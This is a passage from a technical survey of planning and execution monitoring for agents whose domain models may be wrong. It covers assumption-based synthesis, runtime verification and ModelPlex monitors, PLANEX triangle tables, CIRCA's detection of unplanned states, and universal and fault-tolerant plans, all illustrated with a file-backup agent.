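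Aminof and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting what counts as an assumption. They treat the agent and the environment as players who take turns, and they define an assumption as a non-empty set of strategies for the environment. A formula qualifies only if the environment has a strategy that follows the domain model and makes the formula true whatever the agent does. "G *connected*" fails this test, since nothing in the environment can keep the drive connected once the agent ejects it. The designer has to write what was meant, that the drive is disconnected only if the agent ejects it:

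G((*connected* ∧ ¬eject) → X *connected*).

The environment can guarantee this formula. If the agent ejects the drive and stops, the assumption still holds but the goal is not reached, so the shortcut no longer works.

The same test explains an exception that Aminof and colleagues make when they turn the domain model itself into an assumption. Each new state must be on the outcome list only while the agent has respected every precondition. After the agent breaks one, the environment may do anything. Without this exception the formula would fail the test, because the environment cannot force the agent to respect preconditions. The exception covers the partial copy if *copy* means "a complete copy exists", because deleting the original then breaks a precondition and the model does not limit the result.

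With this restriction, a synthesis program can use the implication after all. Aminof and colleagues prove that any strategy that satisfies "assumption → goal" reaches the goal in every environment that guarantees the assumption. They also prove that such a strategy exists whenever the problem has a solution, although some solutions do not satisfy the implication. Suppose a server may ask the agent a question at the start. The assumption is "if the server asks, the agent answers", and the goal is "if the server asks, the agent does not answer". The server cannot force an answer, so it can guarantee the assumption only by staying silent. Every strategy meets the goal against a silent server, so a strategy that would answer any question is a solution. It does not satisfy the implication, because if a server did ask, the agent would answer, making the assumption true and the goal false.

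When assumptions and goals are written in LTL, the worst-case computing time for planning is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, which means that it can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for formulas of length n. Checking whether a formula qualifies as an assumption is equally hard. For finite executions, a designer can instead write the assumption and the goal as finite automata, simple machines that read an execution step by step, and the time is then polynomial in their size. But translating a formula into such an automaton can itself cause a doubly exponential increase in size.

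Fairness adds to the computation, because its formula needs a clause for every combination of state, action and outcome, and 20 variables already give more than a million states. D'Ippolito and colleagues avoid writing the formula by building fairness into the rules of a game. After the agent chooses an action, the environment decides which of the two players picks the outcome. The agent wins if it reaches the goal or if the environment picks infinitely often. To win, the environment must therefore leave every outcome to the agent from some point on. The agent then needs only some path to the goal from wherever it is, which is the defining property of a strong-cyclic plan. Solving the game takes exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary FOND planning.

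The restriction on assumptions requires only that some environment could guarantee the formula, even if the real one doesn't. Suppose the designer assumes that a storage server will always accept connections again eventually. A sturdy enough server could guarantee this, so the formula qualifies. But the real server may crash for good if it gets too many requests, and a plan that floods it is still a valid solution. Aminof and colleagues mention other research in which agents help to some degree to keep assumptions true. Such an agent has to avoid actions that could lead to a violation, so the model has to show which actions those are. If the model doesn't connect requests with crashes, a cooperative agent has no reason to send fewer requests.

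### Plans that reveal a failed assumption

An assumption may be false without the agent noticing, even if the agent does nothing to break it. One example is the backup plan's assumption that every copy is complete.

Albore and Bertoli took up this problem in 2004 for agents that can observe only part of the state. Such an agent often plans on an assumption because it would otherwise have to prepare for too many situations. If the assumption fails, the agent cannot always tell whether it has failed or whether the failure endangers the plan. It may therefore continue with a plan that no longer works, or replan unnecessarily.

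An assumption-based plan is called safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds and a monitor detects every failure of the assumption that puts success at risk. The monitor may miss failures that do not threaten the plan's success. Whether a plan is safe depends on its actions, because some actions produce information that others do not.

The plan "back up, then delete the original" is not safe in this sense. If the agent can compare the backup with the original, it can make the plan safe by deleting the original only if the two match. A planner that searches only for plans that work under the assumption that every copy is complete would leave out this comparison, because it adds nothing under that assumption.

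Albore and Bertoli extended an existing planner to produce safe plans. In their experiments, these plans kept replanning to a minimum and were still efficient to generate. Later work extended the approach to assumptions written in LTL.

"Safe" here means detecting a failed assumption, which does not undo damage. If an agent deleted the original before comparing the copy with a stored checksum, it would learn that the copy is incomplete, but the missing half of the file would be gone. To prevent harm, a designer has to require the check before the irreversible step.

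### Three verdicts

The monitor in such a system is a program that reads the execution as it happens and gives a new verdict after every state. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, describe the general technique, runtime verification, as checking a single finite execution rather than all possible ones. The monitor does not need a model of the system, but it usually needs to observe the system fully.

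The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula will be true however the execution continues, "violated" if it will be false however the execution continues, and "undecided" otherwise. Some formulas can never get certain verdicts while the execution is still going on:

| Formula | When it is satisfied | When it is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Every change is on the outcome list | never | at the first unlisted change |
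| The agent eventually reaches the goal | when the agent reaches it | never |
| Retrying is fair | never | never |
| One of the first ten backups succeeds | at the first success | at the tenth failure |

A monitor for fairness is useless because its verdict is always "undecided". A monitor for the outcome list can detect a violation while the plan is running, but it can't yet confirm that every outcome will be on the list. If the plan ends without a violation, the verdict for that run changes to "satisfied", because the assumption can no longer become false.

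A monitor that also assumes the domain model can reach verdicts earlier. Because the backup plan is strong, the monitor could report "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as satisfied before the first action. But that verdict only repeats what the planner already proved. The monitor adds information only if it checks the model against the outcomes observed during execution.

### A monitor for the backup plan

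We can derive a monitor for C directly from the outcome lists. Write *orig*, *copy* and *fail* for the values before an action, and *orig*⁺, *copy*⁺ and *fail*⁺ for the values the agent observes afterwards. The monitor remembers the last observation and the last action, and then checks one condition:

- After "backup", *orig*⁺ = *orig*. In addition, either *copy*⁺ is true and *fail*⁺ = *fail*, or *fail*⁺ is true and *copy*⁺ = *copy*.
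- After "delete original", *orig*⁺ is false, *copy*⁺ = *copy* and *fail*⁺ = *fail*.
- If the agent has done nothing since the last observation, all three values are unchanged.

If the condition is false, C is violated. The next table shows the monitor applied to the gaps in the backup model and to the harmless false alarm, in which the tool makes a good copy but reports a failure.

| What happens | True facts that the agent observes | Alarm? | The file at that moment |
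|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut interrupts the backup | none, after "backup" | yes | lost |
| The tool reports a failure by mistake | *orig*, *copy* and *fail*, after "backup" | yes | safe |
| The cleanup job removes the copy before the agent looks | *orig*, after "backup" | yes | safe |
| The cleanup job removes the copy just before the deletion | none, after "delete original" | yes | lost |
| The tool writes only half the file | *orig* and *copy*, then *copy* | no | half lost |

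The monitor detects every unlisted change in the three variables, but in two of the four cases the file is already gone. In the other two, the agent could continue, and it can determine this by comparing the observed state with what the rest of the plan needs.

A second observation immediately before the deletion would catch most runs in which the cleanup job removes the copy late. The agent would see that *copy* had become false without any action of its own, and could stop before deleting anything. The job can still run between that observation and the deletion, so monitoring is not a substitute for changing the plan, such as by locking the folder first.

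A well-timed observation is not enough to detect the partial copy. Suppose the designer has added the variable *complete* and the third outcome of "backup", but the agent cannot observe *complete*. The monitor then has to track every state the agent could be in. After each action, it collects all the states that the action's listed outcomes could produce from those states and discards the ones that conflict with the new observation.

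After a backup produces a copy, two states remain possible, one with a complete copy and one with a partial copy. Two are still possible after the deletion, and the harm condition ("not *orig* and not *complete*") is true in the one with the partial copy. The verdict on G ¬harm is therefore "undecided", even though the plan is over. Comparing the files before the deletion would leave only one state. If no state remains, the observations fit no execution of the model, and the monitor reports a violation.

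Longer outcome lists make this kind of monitor less sensitive. The catch-all list allows all eight states after "backup", so the monitor never raises an alarm at that step.

### Monitors derived from a safety proof

Writing the conditions by hand is easy for three variables. For a car or an aircraft, the model contains differential equations, and a designer can easily omit a condition that the safety proof needs. ModelPlex is a method that derives the conditions from the model and proves that they are sufficient. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) builds on it. *ModelPlex*, the full article on the method, distinguishes it from ordinary runtime verification, which monitors a property without an earlier proof. ModelPlex checks whether the model is adequate, so that a proof about the model also applies to the current run.

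The designer first proves that the model is safe. Let α be one round of the model, in which the controller makes a choice and the physics then runs for a while. Let A be the conditions at the start and S the safety condition. The designer proves

A → [α*] S,

where α* means any number of rounds and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof uses an invariant J, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every round, and implies S.

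Two successive measurements, x and x⁺, fit the model if at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺. Mitsch and Platzer write this condition as ⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x), where the x in parentheses is the value after the run. For example, if the model says that x grows at the rate x² + x, a measurement of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but a measurement of 2 followed by anything lower does not.

Checking this condition directly would require solving the model's equations while the system runs. ModelPlex instead uses a proof to convert the condition in advance into an arithmetic formula over x and x⁺. At run time, the monitor only inserts the measurements and evaluates the formula.

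If J was true at the last measurement and the new measurement fits the model, J is also true at the new one, because every round of the model preserves it. The system is therefore safe at that point. This is the induction behind the transfer result for plans, except that the monitor checks coverage at each step instead of assuming it for every step in advance.

Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the safety condition itself fails for physical systems because the alarm can come too late. Their example is a requirement that a car stay at least one foot from other cars. By the time a monitor detects that the distance has fallen below one foot, a collision may already be unavoidable. A monitor derived from the proof checks the stopping distance at the current speed, so it raises an alarm while the car can still brake. The backup agent faces the same problem, since a monitor that checks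 only for "not *orig* and not *copy*" detects the loss only once the file is gone.

When a ModelPlex check fails, a simple fallback controller takes over. The older Simplex design also combines a monitor with a fallback. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex differs from Simplex in that its monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model rather than only the controller.

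Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about the fallback, which differ in what a monitor can guarantee. One covers bad decisions by the controller. In their main example, an aircraft that can either fly straight or circle must avoid another that flies in a straight line. The model permits each choice only for certain relative positions and headings. A monitor can check a command against these conditions before it takes physical effect and replace it if it violates them. J then remains true as long as the physics follows the model.

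The other theorem concerns physics that departs from the model. The monitor can detect a departure only from its effects, so it raises an alarm only after the unexpected change has happened. The theorem shows that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the start of the step in which the violation occurred, but not that the system can recover from its state at the time of the alarm. Frequent measurements and wide safety margins help in practice, because less can go wrong within one step.

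The backup agent can encounter both kinds of violation. If faulty code tries to delete the original in s0, a monitor can block the command before anything is lost, but no fallback can restore the file if a power cut destroys it during a backup.

Real sensors and actuators are also inexact. If a wheel slips, for example, a car brakes less than its controller commanded. Mitsch and Platzer model this by letting the actual effect differ from the command by up to a fixed amount, Δ. They also treat imprecise measurements, where the monitor must infer facts about unobserved variables from changes in observed ones. A larger Δ means fewer alarms over harmless deviations, but the safety proof must then hold for larger disturbances, just as a strong plan must handle every outcome on a longer list.

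### Robots that revise their assumptions

Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, automatically synthesize robot controllers from a formal specification. These controllers contain recovery transitions, which let the robot continue towards its goals whenever possible after an environment assumption is violated. This helps if the violation is temporary, such as when a door closes once but the designer assumed it would stay open.

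Wong and colleagues also handle cases in which the user doesn't know what to assume. The robot starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates them whenever an observation violates one. If the backup agent worked this way, it might start by assuming that "backup" in s0 leads to s1 or s2. After the cleanup job removes a copy and the agent finds itself back in s0, it would add s0 to the possible outcomes. It would then need a new plan, which might be weaker than the old one.

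*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) describes the approach of Wong and colleagues as only semi-automatic, because it needs the user's help if no controller can satisfy the revised specification. Its own method is meant to recover automatically from violations with various causes, including other systems that do not cooperate, failures of the robot's own skills, changes in the environment's layout, and unexpected user input.

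Revising an assumption after a violation protects later runs, but it protects the current run only if the agent can still recover. If an interrupted backup destroys the original file, a backup agent learns that its tool can do this, but the file is already lost. The revision may also leave the agent with no plan that guarantees the goal. For this reason, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues consider simplifying assumptions inevitable in *Robust degradation and enhancement of robot mission behaviour in unpredictable environments*, and they give the robot a stack of models instead of a single one.

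## Detecting states the plan did not provide for

If the cleanup job removes the copy before the backup agent looks, the monitor for the outcome list raises an alarm, although the agent only has to make another copy. The monitor has found a discrepancy, which is an observed state that differs from every state the model predicted at that point. Some discrepancies ruin a plan and others leave it intact, so the agent also needs a way to tell whether it can continue. It can run three tests on the state it observes:

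- Prediction: is the state on the outcome list of the last action?
- Membership: is it one of the states the plan provides for, whichever action came before?
- Requirements: are the facts that the plan depends on from here still true?

Each test accepts more states than the one before. After "backup" in s0, the prediction test accepts two of the model's eight states (s1 and s2), the membership test accepts four (s0 to s3), and the requirements test accepts seven.

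An agent that follows a policy almost runs the membership test each time it looks up its next action. But the backup policy has no action for s2 and s3, where the agent is meant to stop, or for states it was never meant to reach. The program therefore also has to store the intended stopping states to tell the two apart. If a surprise takes the agent to a state in the set, the planner's proof applies again from there, since a strong plan reaches its goal from every state it provides for. The agent loses only the limit on the total number of steps, because each surprise can add more.

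### Triangle tables

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built an early version of the requirements test for Shakey, a mobile robot that could push boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) considered it too inefficient to make a new plan after every step. Instead, they stored each plan in a triangle table, which shows the facts each action needs and where those facts come from.

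In their example, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two actions:

| | True from the start | Made true by "go to room 2" | Made true by "push the box to room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for "go to room 2" | robot in room 1; a door joins the rooms | | |
| Needed for "push the box to room 1" | box in room 2; a door joins the rooms | robot in room 2 | |
| Needed for the goal | the object is a box | | box in room 1 |

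Fikes and colleagues use the term "kernel" for the facts that must be true for the robot to carry out the plan from a given action onwards. These facts are in that action's row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the action's own. The kernel for pushing contains four facts: the robot is in room 2, the box is in room 2, a door joins the rooms, and the object is a box. It leaves out "box in room 1" because the push will make that true. If every fact in a kernel is true, the robot can carry out the rest of the plan, since each action adds the facts in its own column and so makes the next kernel true.

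After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and runs the action that belongs to the first true kernel. Suppose the robot returns to room 1 but loses the box on the way, leaving it in room 2. The goal and the kernel for pushing are false, but the kernel for the first action is true, so the robot goes back to room 2. If someone has moved the box to room 1, the robot stops. If no kernel is true, STRIPS has to make a new plan.

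PLANEX can also substitute other objects for those in the original plan. If a robot going through a second room to reach a third finds the door between them locked, PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan to send it through a fourth room instead.

Fritz's survey *Execution Monitoring* (2005) points out that this procedure can loop forever if the model is wrong about an action's effects. The backup agent gets stuck this way when it tries to delete a read-only file. A limit on the number of attempts would end the loop but not reveal the cause.

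### Working backwards from the goal

Fritz also observes that a kernel is the result of regression, a technique that works backwards through the plan from the goal, computing what must be true before each action for the rest of the plan to achieve the goal. Simple tables are enough for STRIPS because its actions have one outcome each and its goals cannot contain "not" or "or". Regression also handles richer models.

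Take a plan with actions a₁, …, aₙ that stops as soon as its goal G is true. Let Nᵢ be the condition that must hold before aᵢ, and let Nₙ₊₁ be G. Then

Nᵢ = (the precondition of aᵢ) ∧ (after every listed outcome of aᵢ, G or Nᵢ₊₁ is true).

This is the backward rule for finding strong plans, applied to one fixed plan. For the backup plan it gives three conditions:

- N₃, the goal, is (*copy* ∧ ¬*orig*) ∨ *fail*.
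- N₂, for "delete original", is *copy*. The deletion requires a copy and leaves it in place, so the goal holds afterwards.
- N₁, for "backup", is *orig*. One listed outcome makes *copy* true, which satisfies N₂, and the other makes *fail* true, which satisfies the goal.

The agent can stop or continue from some point in the plan if at least one of these conditions is true. Their disjunction simplifies to *orig* ∨ *copy* ∨ *fail*, which seven of the eight states satisfy.

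One of the seven is the state in which only *fail* is true. This state satisfies both the goal and the harm condition. To exclude it, the designer has to add "*orig* or *copy*" to G and to every Nᵢ. The test then accepts six states, each with at least one version of the file.

Fritz gives another example of a plan that can still reach its goal but should not continue. An agent has to fell a tree and carry it home, and her doctor has told her to rest whenever she is very tired. The planner expects the tree to take five chops and schedules a rest after the third. If she is exhausted after two, the third chop is still possible and the remaining steps still lead to the goal, but she would faint. The planner used the doctor's rule to place the rest, but the finished list of actions does not include the rule. Fritz and his coauthors had earlier proposed marking each step with the conditions the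 planner relied on, here "not tired" before each chop, and discarding the plan if a marked condition is false.

An agent can also test a plan by simulating its remaining steps from the observed state. Fritz describes a 1998 proposal by De Giacomo and colleagues that treats a discrepancy as irrelevant if the simulation succeeds. Another system simulates a sample of possible futures, so whether it finds a problem depends partly on how many it simulates. Regression, by contrast, does most of its computation before the agent acts, so the agent only has to evaluate formulas during execution.

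### The three tests on the backup agent

The table shows the results of applying the tests to the gaps in the backup model, using the requirements test without the addition. It also includes the harmless false alarm and a deletion that has no effect and reports no error.

| What happens | True facts that the agent observes | Prediction | Membership | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut interrupts the backup and destroys the file | none, after "backup" | fails | fails | fails |
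| The tool makes a good copy but reports a failure | *orig*, *copy* and *fail*, after "backup" | fails | fails | passes: stop |
| The cleanup job removes the copy before the agent looks | *orig*, after "backup" | fails | passes: back up again | passes: back up again |
| The deletion does nothing | *orig* and *copy*, after "delete original" | fails | passes: delete again | passes: delete again |
| The cleanup job removes the copy just before the deletion | none, after "delete original" | fails | fails | fails |
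| The tool writes only half the file | *orig* and *copy*, then *copy* | passes | passes | passes |

The tests disagree only in the three cases where the agent can recover or has already finished, and in those cases the prediction test wrongly indicates danger. Fritz notes that textbook problems tend to hide this issue because their designers model only the facts that matter, so almost any discrepancy affects the plan. Outside textbooks, agents observe many small deviations and unrelated events.

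The power cut and the late cleanup job make all three tests fail, but only after the file is gone. If the agent senses the copy again before the deletion, it can usually catch the cleanup job in time. It is then in s0, and it backs up again under both the membership and requirements tests.

Regression shows where to put such a check. "Backup" makes *copy* true and "delete original" needs it, so the agent depends on *copy* between the two actions. Fritz describes a method by Musliner and colleagues that finds these intervals and inserts actions that check the condition during them. He also describes four criteria that Doyle and colleagues proposed in 1986 for choosing what to monitor: how uncertain a fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the agent can recover if it is false. All four favor checking the copy before the deletion, which the agent cannot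 undo.

No test detects the partial copy. The agent would have to sense whether the copy is complete, and regression cannot produce that test because the model has no variable for completeness. Even if the designer adds the variable *complete*, regression will not produce a test for it unless the goal, the harm condition or a precondition mentions it.

The prediction test is useful even when the agent can continue, because a failure is evidence that the model is wrong. The requirements test uses the same outcome lists to conclude that the rest of the plan will work, so that conclusion is less reliable once "backup" has produced a result that its list omits. A cautious agent would therefore record the discrepancy, and might ask for help before doing anything irreversible, even if the plan still passes the requirements test.

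### Unhandled states in a flight simulator

Each test takes time and sensor readings, which may be scarce in a system that has to meet deadlines. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1997) addresses this problem in the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA), which is used to fly a simulated aircraft. In CIRCA, a planner works out which actions the system needs, and a scheduler arranges them into a repeating cycle of tests and responses. A separate real-time system runs the cycle. The model includes exogenous events, each with a probability that depends on time. If an event would cause a failure such as a crash, the planner has to plan an action that prevents the failure in time.

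Atkins and colleagues argue that a system will notice unexpected states only if it has an explicit task of looking for them. They divide the states that the model can represent as follows:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Handled | The plan avoids failure and can reach the goal. |
| Dead-end | The plan avoids failure but cannot reach the goal from here. |
| Removed | The planner knew the state was possible but ignored it as improbable, because it could not schedule all the necessary actions. |
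| Imminent-failure | The planner considered the state unreachable, and one modeled event would lead from it to failure. |

Some states belong to both of the last two classes, and others to none of the four. A dead end may exist "by necessity", because no available action leads to the goal, or "by choice", because the planner did not select one. (Chrpa and colleagues use "dead end" only for states from which no plan can reach the goal.)

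If the system reaches an imminent-failure state that the planner did not deliberately ignore, the model contains an error, because that state should be unreachable according to the model. To recognise such states in advance, the designer needs to know what immediately precedes a failure, but not everything that could lead up to it. For example, a designer who knows that landing an aircraft with the gear up causes a crash does not have to list every fault that can retract the gear.

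The planner builds a list of states for each of the three unhandled classes. To find dead ends, it follows the plan from every reachable state and keeps the states that have no path to the goal. To find removed states, it puts the improbable events back in and repeats its search from the reachable states. To find imminent-failure states, it lists every state in which an event leading to failure could occur, then deletes those the plan can reach.

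The real-time system would waste time comparing its sensor readings with every entry on these lists, so the planner passes each list to ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. ID3 takes the unhandled states as positive examples and reachable states as negative ones, and looks for a small set of tests that separates them. If the gear is down in every reachable state and up in every state on the list, testing the gear is enough, even though the aircraft's model has seven variables.

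When a test detects an unhandled state, the real-time system sends the values of all the variables to the planner. The planner chooses a suitable subgoal and works out which states the aircraft could reach under the old plan while it waits for a new one. The planner then makes a plan that works from any of those states.

In the experiment, the aircraft took off, flew a circuit and turned towards the runway. The landing gear retracted just after it began its final approach. Its best response was to abandon the landing, fly another circuit and lower the gear on the way. Atkins and colleagues report seven runs, which differed in what the model contained and whether the system used the detection tests:

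| Run | Command to lower the gear | Gear retraction in the model | State detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not applicable | no | none (no tests) | landed with the gear up and crashed |
| 2 | not applicable | yes | none (no tests) | flew straight ahead until it ran out of fuel and crashed |
| 3 | no | yes | dead end by necessity | flew circuits until it ran out of fuel and crashed |
| 4 | no | yes | dead end by necessity | the gear extended by itself; landed |
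| 5 | yes | yes | dead end by choice | lowered the gear; landed |
| 6 | yes, but slow | yes, as improbable | removed | lowered the gear; landed |
| 7 | yes | no | imminent failure | lowered the gear; landed |

Both aircraft without detection crashed, and all three with detection and a working command landed. Runs 3 and 4 had detection but no command, so their results depended on luck. Runs 1 and 7 give the clearest evidence that detection can make up for an incomplete model. In both, the model did not include the possibility of the gear retracting, but in run 7 a test for imminent failure caught the problem in time.

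Seven staged runs show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would save an aircraft. The designers had included in the model a variable for the gear and the fact that landing without it causes a crash. The scenario therefore tests the mechanism against a missing event, but not against a missing variable. Atkins and colleagues exclude states that the model cannot represent, because detecting them would require a program that discovers new variables. They describe the gear problem as relatively simple and report similar results for a scenario in which another aircraft is on a collision course.

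Runs 2 and 3 also show the problem of a missing variable, though Atkins and colleagues do not discuss them this way. The planner treated holding altitude with the gear up as safe because no modeled event led from that state to a failure. The aircraft then ran out of fuel, which is not among the variables that Atkins and colleagues list.

Detection takes time that other tasks also need. A removed state is one whose response the scheduler could not fit in, and the test for that state has to fit into the same schedule. This can work because a test can take less time than a response. For example, checking whether the gear is up is faster than lowering it. Building the tests also takes a lot of computation, since the list of imminent-failure states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Atkins and colleagues hope to work from a random sample of these states and stop ID3 at a deadline,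 which would make the tests less accurate.

CIRCA tests for separate classes of states because a single test for any state outside the plan's reachable set would require giving ID3 a list of all the states the model can represent, which could take too long to build. CIRCA therefore has no test for states that belong to none of its classes. From such a state, the system may return to its plan, drift into an imminent-failure state that it can detect, or stay safe forever without reaching its goal.

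The new plan must also be ready before the failure occurs. Atkins and colleagues assume that the aircraft is high enough and far enough from the runway for this, but acknowledge that CIRCA's replanning has no guaranteed time limit. They suggest limiting the planning time or preparing responses in advance. The gear retracts while the aircraft is still in the air, so there is a warning state between the fault and the crash. A power cut during a backup leaves no time for either remedy, because the first state the backup agent observes afterwards is the loss itself.

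### Evidence from teammates

All these tests rely on the agent's own sensors. If the gear sensor wrongly reports that the gear is down, CIRCA's tests cannot detect the error. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, make this criticism of the CIRCA study and propose that agents in a team also use one another's behavior as evidence. For example, a driver who cannot see an obstacle may infer that there is one when another car swerves.

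They developed the idea after collecting dozens of failures among simulated helicopter pilots. In one case, two attack helicopters and a scout had to fly to a landmark. The attackers were supposed to land there while the scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor missed the landmark, so the attacker flew on with the scout, even though it could see that the other had landed.

The SAM system infers what each teammate is doing from its observable behavior and compares this with the agent's own activity. When an activity belongs to the whole team, every member should be carrying it out. If a teammate has switched from "fly the route" to "wait at the point" while the agent is still flying, the team is no longer coordinated. SAM then looks for a belief that would explain the switch. The team stops flying the route when it meets an enemy or reaches the landmark, but it starts waiting only at the landmark.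 The teammate must therefore believe that it has reached the landmark, and the agent adopts this belief.

Kaminka and Tambe tested every combination of helicopters that could miss the landmark. Only one helicopter used SAM. It was an attacker in half the tests and the scout in the other half. At least one helicopter failed in 14 cases. SAM detected 11 of these and diagnosed nine, and the team recovered in all nine. By their account, methods that consider only the agent's own sensors would have detected none of the 14.

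In two of the three missed cases, all the helicopters failed together, so there was no difference between them to observe. In the third, both attackers missed the landmark and the scout correctly flew on, which looked the same as continuing along the route. Recovery also depends on the teammate being right. SAM assumes that sensors may miss a landmark but never report one that isn't there.

A teammate could help the backup agent detect the partial copy, which its own tests miss. Suppose the teammate opens each copy and starts a new backup if the file is incomplete. The backup agent could notice that its teammate is again backing up a file that should be ready for deletion, and wait. It doesn't need the variable *complete* to notice this, but it would need that variable to work out the reason as SAM does. If both agents judge copies only by their names, neither will detect the partial copy.

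### Explaining a surprise

An agent that knows why its prediction failed can avoid repeating an action that will fail again. In 2005, the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected as it crossed a dune. They could not fully see its surroundings, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and made a plan to free it.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automates this kind of reasoning. The agent's model includes facts it cannot observe and events that always occur as soon as their preconditions hold. The agent keeps an account of its observations, its actions and the events it believes occurred. When a new observation contradicts this account, the algorithm can add an event, remove an assumed one, or change an initial assumption about a hidden fact. It looks for an account that fits all the observations with as few changes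 as possible.

In their example, a rover tries to drive from location L0 to L1, but the next observation shows it still at L0. The algorithm removes the predicted move and then has to explain why it did not occur. One of the preconditions for moving must have been false. The agent had observed the rover at L0, so that precondition held. But moving also requires that there be no sand pit at L0, and pits are hidden. The algorithm infers that there was a pit from the start, and the planner can then have the rover dig itself out. PLANEX has no precondition about pits in its table, so it would order the same move again.

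Molineaux and colleagues compared the agent with a version that replanned after surprises without explaining them. Explaining surprises raised the share of goals achieved from 65.3% to 78.7% on 25 random problems with rovers, and from 52.5% to 76.0% on 25 problems with satellites. The advantage grew with the number of hidden obstacles. When each type of obstacle had a 30% chance of being at any location, the rovers that explained surprises achieved goals 50% more often than those that did not.

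The simulated worlds contained only obstacles and events that the agent's model also described, so the results do not show how the method performs when the model is incomplete. If the algorithm finds no explanation, the agent discards its account and starts again from the latest observation. The agent may also choose a wrong explanation, which it can revise when later observations contradict it.

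The backup agent could use this method if its model included the cleanup job and a hidden fact representing whether the job is active. It would first assume that the job is inactive. When a copy disappeared, it would infer that the job had run, and could lock the folder before trying again. If the model did not include the job, the algorithm would have no event to explain the missing copy, and the agent would back up to the unlocked folder again.

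## Plans that prepare for faults and wrong models

Once a test shows that something unexpected has happened, the agent still has to decide what to do. A designer can prepare for this in several ways, which differ in how much the planner works out beforehand and what the agent can still guarantee afterwards.

### An action for every state

A strong plan has actions only for the states that its listed outcomes can produce. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed universal plans, which prescribe an action for every state the model can express. The agent's next action depends only on the state it observes, so the plan still applies if an accident or sabotage produced that state.

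For the backup agent, a universal plan has eight entries:

| True facts | Action |
|---|---|
| *orig* | backup |
| *orig*, *copy* | delete original |
| *copy* | stop |
| *fail*, with or without the others (four states) | stop |
| none | none available |

With this table, the agent recovers from an early cleanup job and stops after a false alarm, as it does under the requirements test. The agent regains its original guarantee if the model still has a strong plan from the new state and the outcome lists are right from then on. The table still has the same entry for a partial copy as for a complete one.

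A table for n variables has 2ⁿ entries, so it is short for three variables but grows exponentially as more are added. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argues that this growth makes universal plans impractical for problems of interesting size, even if computing the entries takes no effort. Since a large table might have a compact description, he counts the electronic circuits that could implement it.

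Suppose the agent reads n independent yes-or-no sensors and controls a switches. It can face 2ⁿ situations and can set the switches in 2ᵃ ways in each, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. A circuit with g gates has at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) designs, because each gate is one of 16 types and each gate input and switch connects to some gate or sensor. There can be as many designs as plans only if g is on the order of 2ⁿ. With 20 sensors and one switch, there are 2^1,048,576 plans but fewer than 2^306,000 circuits with 10,000 gates, so almost none of the plans fit on a circuit of that size.

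This result is about the average plan, and the plans that agents need may be simpler. Ginsberg accepts this possibility but thinks Schoppers has to show that they are. His counterexample is a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Nils Nilsson had found a compact universal plan for this task, but only by giving the robot special sensors, one of which reports how much of the word is already in place.

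Ginsberg also reconsiders Schoppers's example, in which a baby keeps moving the blocks. A universal plan might have the robot put the first block back every time. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best response may depend on whose baby it is, so the plan needs many more variables than the positions of the blocks.

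The winter 1989 issue of AI Magazine printed Ginsberg's article with replies from David Chapman and Schoppers. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes a program called Blockhead that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. The fruitcake problem therefore no longer supports Ginsberg's case, but Blockhead does not refute his counting argument, since one structured problem can have a compact solution even if most problems do not.

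Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) made the objection more precise in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*. They consider universal plans whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the planning problem. They prove that such plans cannot satisfy even a weak form of completeness (roughly, reaching the goal whenever it is reachable) unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* adds that the problem becomes trivial if either the size limit or the time limit is dropped. An enormous table can be fast to consult, and a small program can run a planner every time it needs an action.

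Ginsberg does not object to planning ahead for all reasonably likely contingencies. For the rest, he thinks the agent must either replan or accept the limits of what its designers prepared.

### Plans that tolerate k faults

One way to select the likely contingencies is to plan for only a limited number of failures in a single run. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, observe that many actions have uncertain outcomes only because they occasionally fail, and that almost any action can fail. A strong plan must handle every combination of failures, so often no strong plan exists. They compare a plan that handles a limited number of failures to a twin-engined aircraft, which can survive the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

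In their model, each action has one primary effect, which is what normally happens, and may have several secondary effects, which are faults. A k-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal in every execution with at most k faults. To define this exactly, they add a counter f to the state, starting at 0:

- A primary effect changes the state as usual and leaves f unchanged.
- A secondary effect changes the state and raises f by one, and is possible only while f < k.

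A plan is k-fault tolerant if it is a strong plan for this extended problem, so any algorithm for strong plans can find one.

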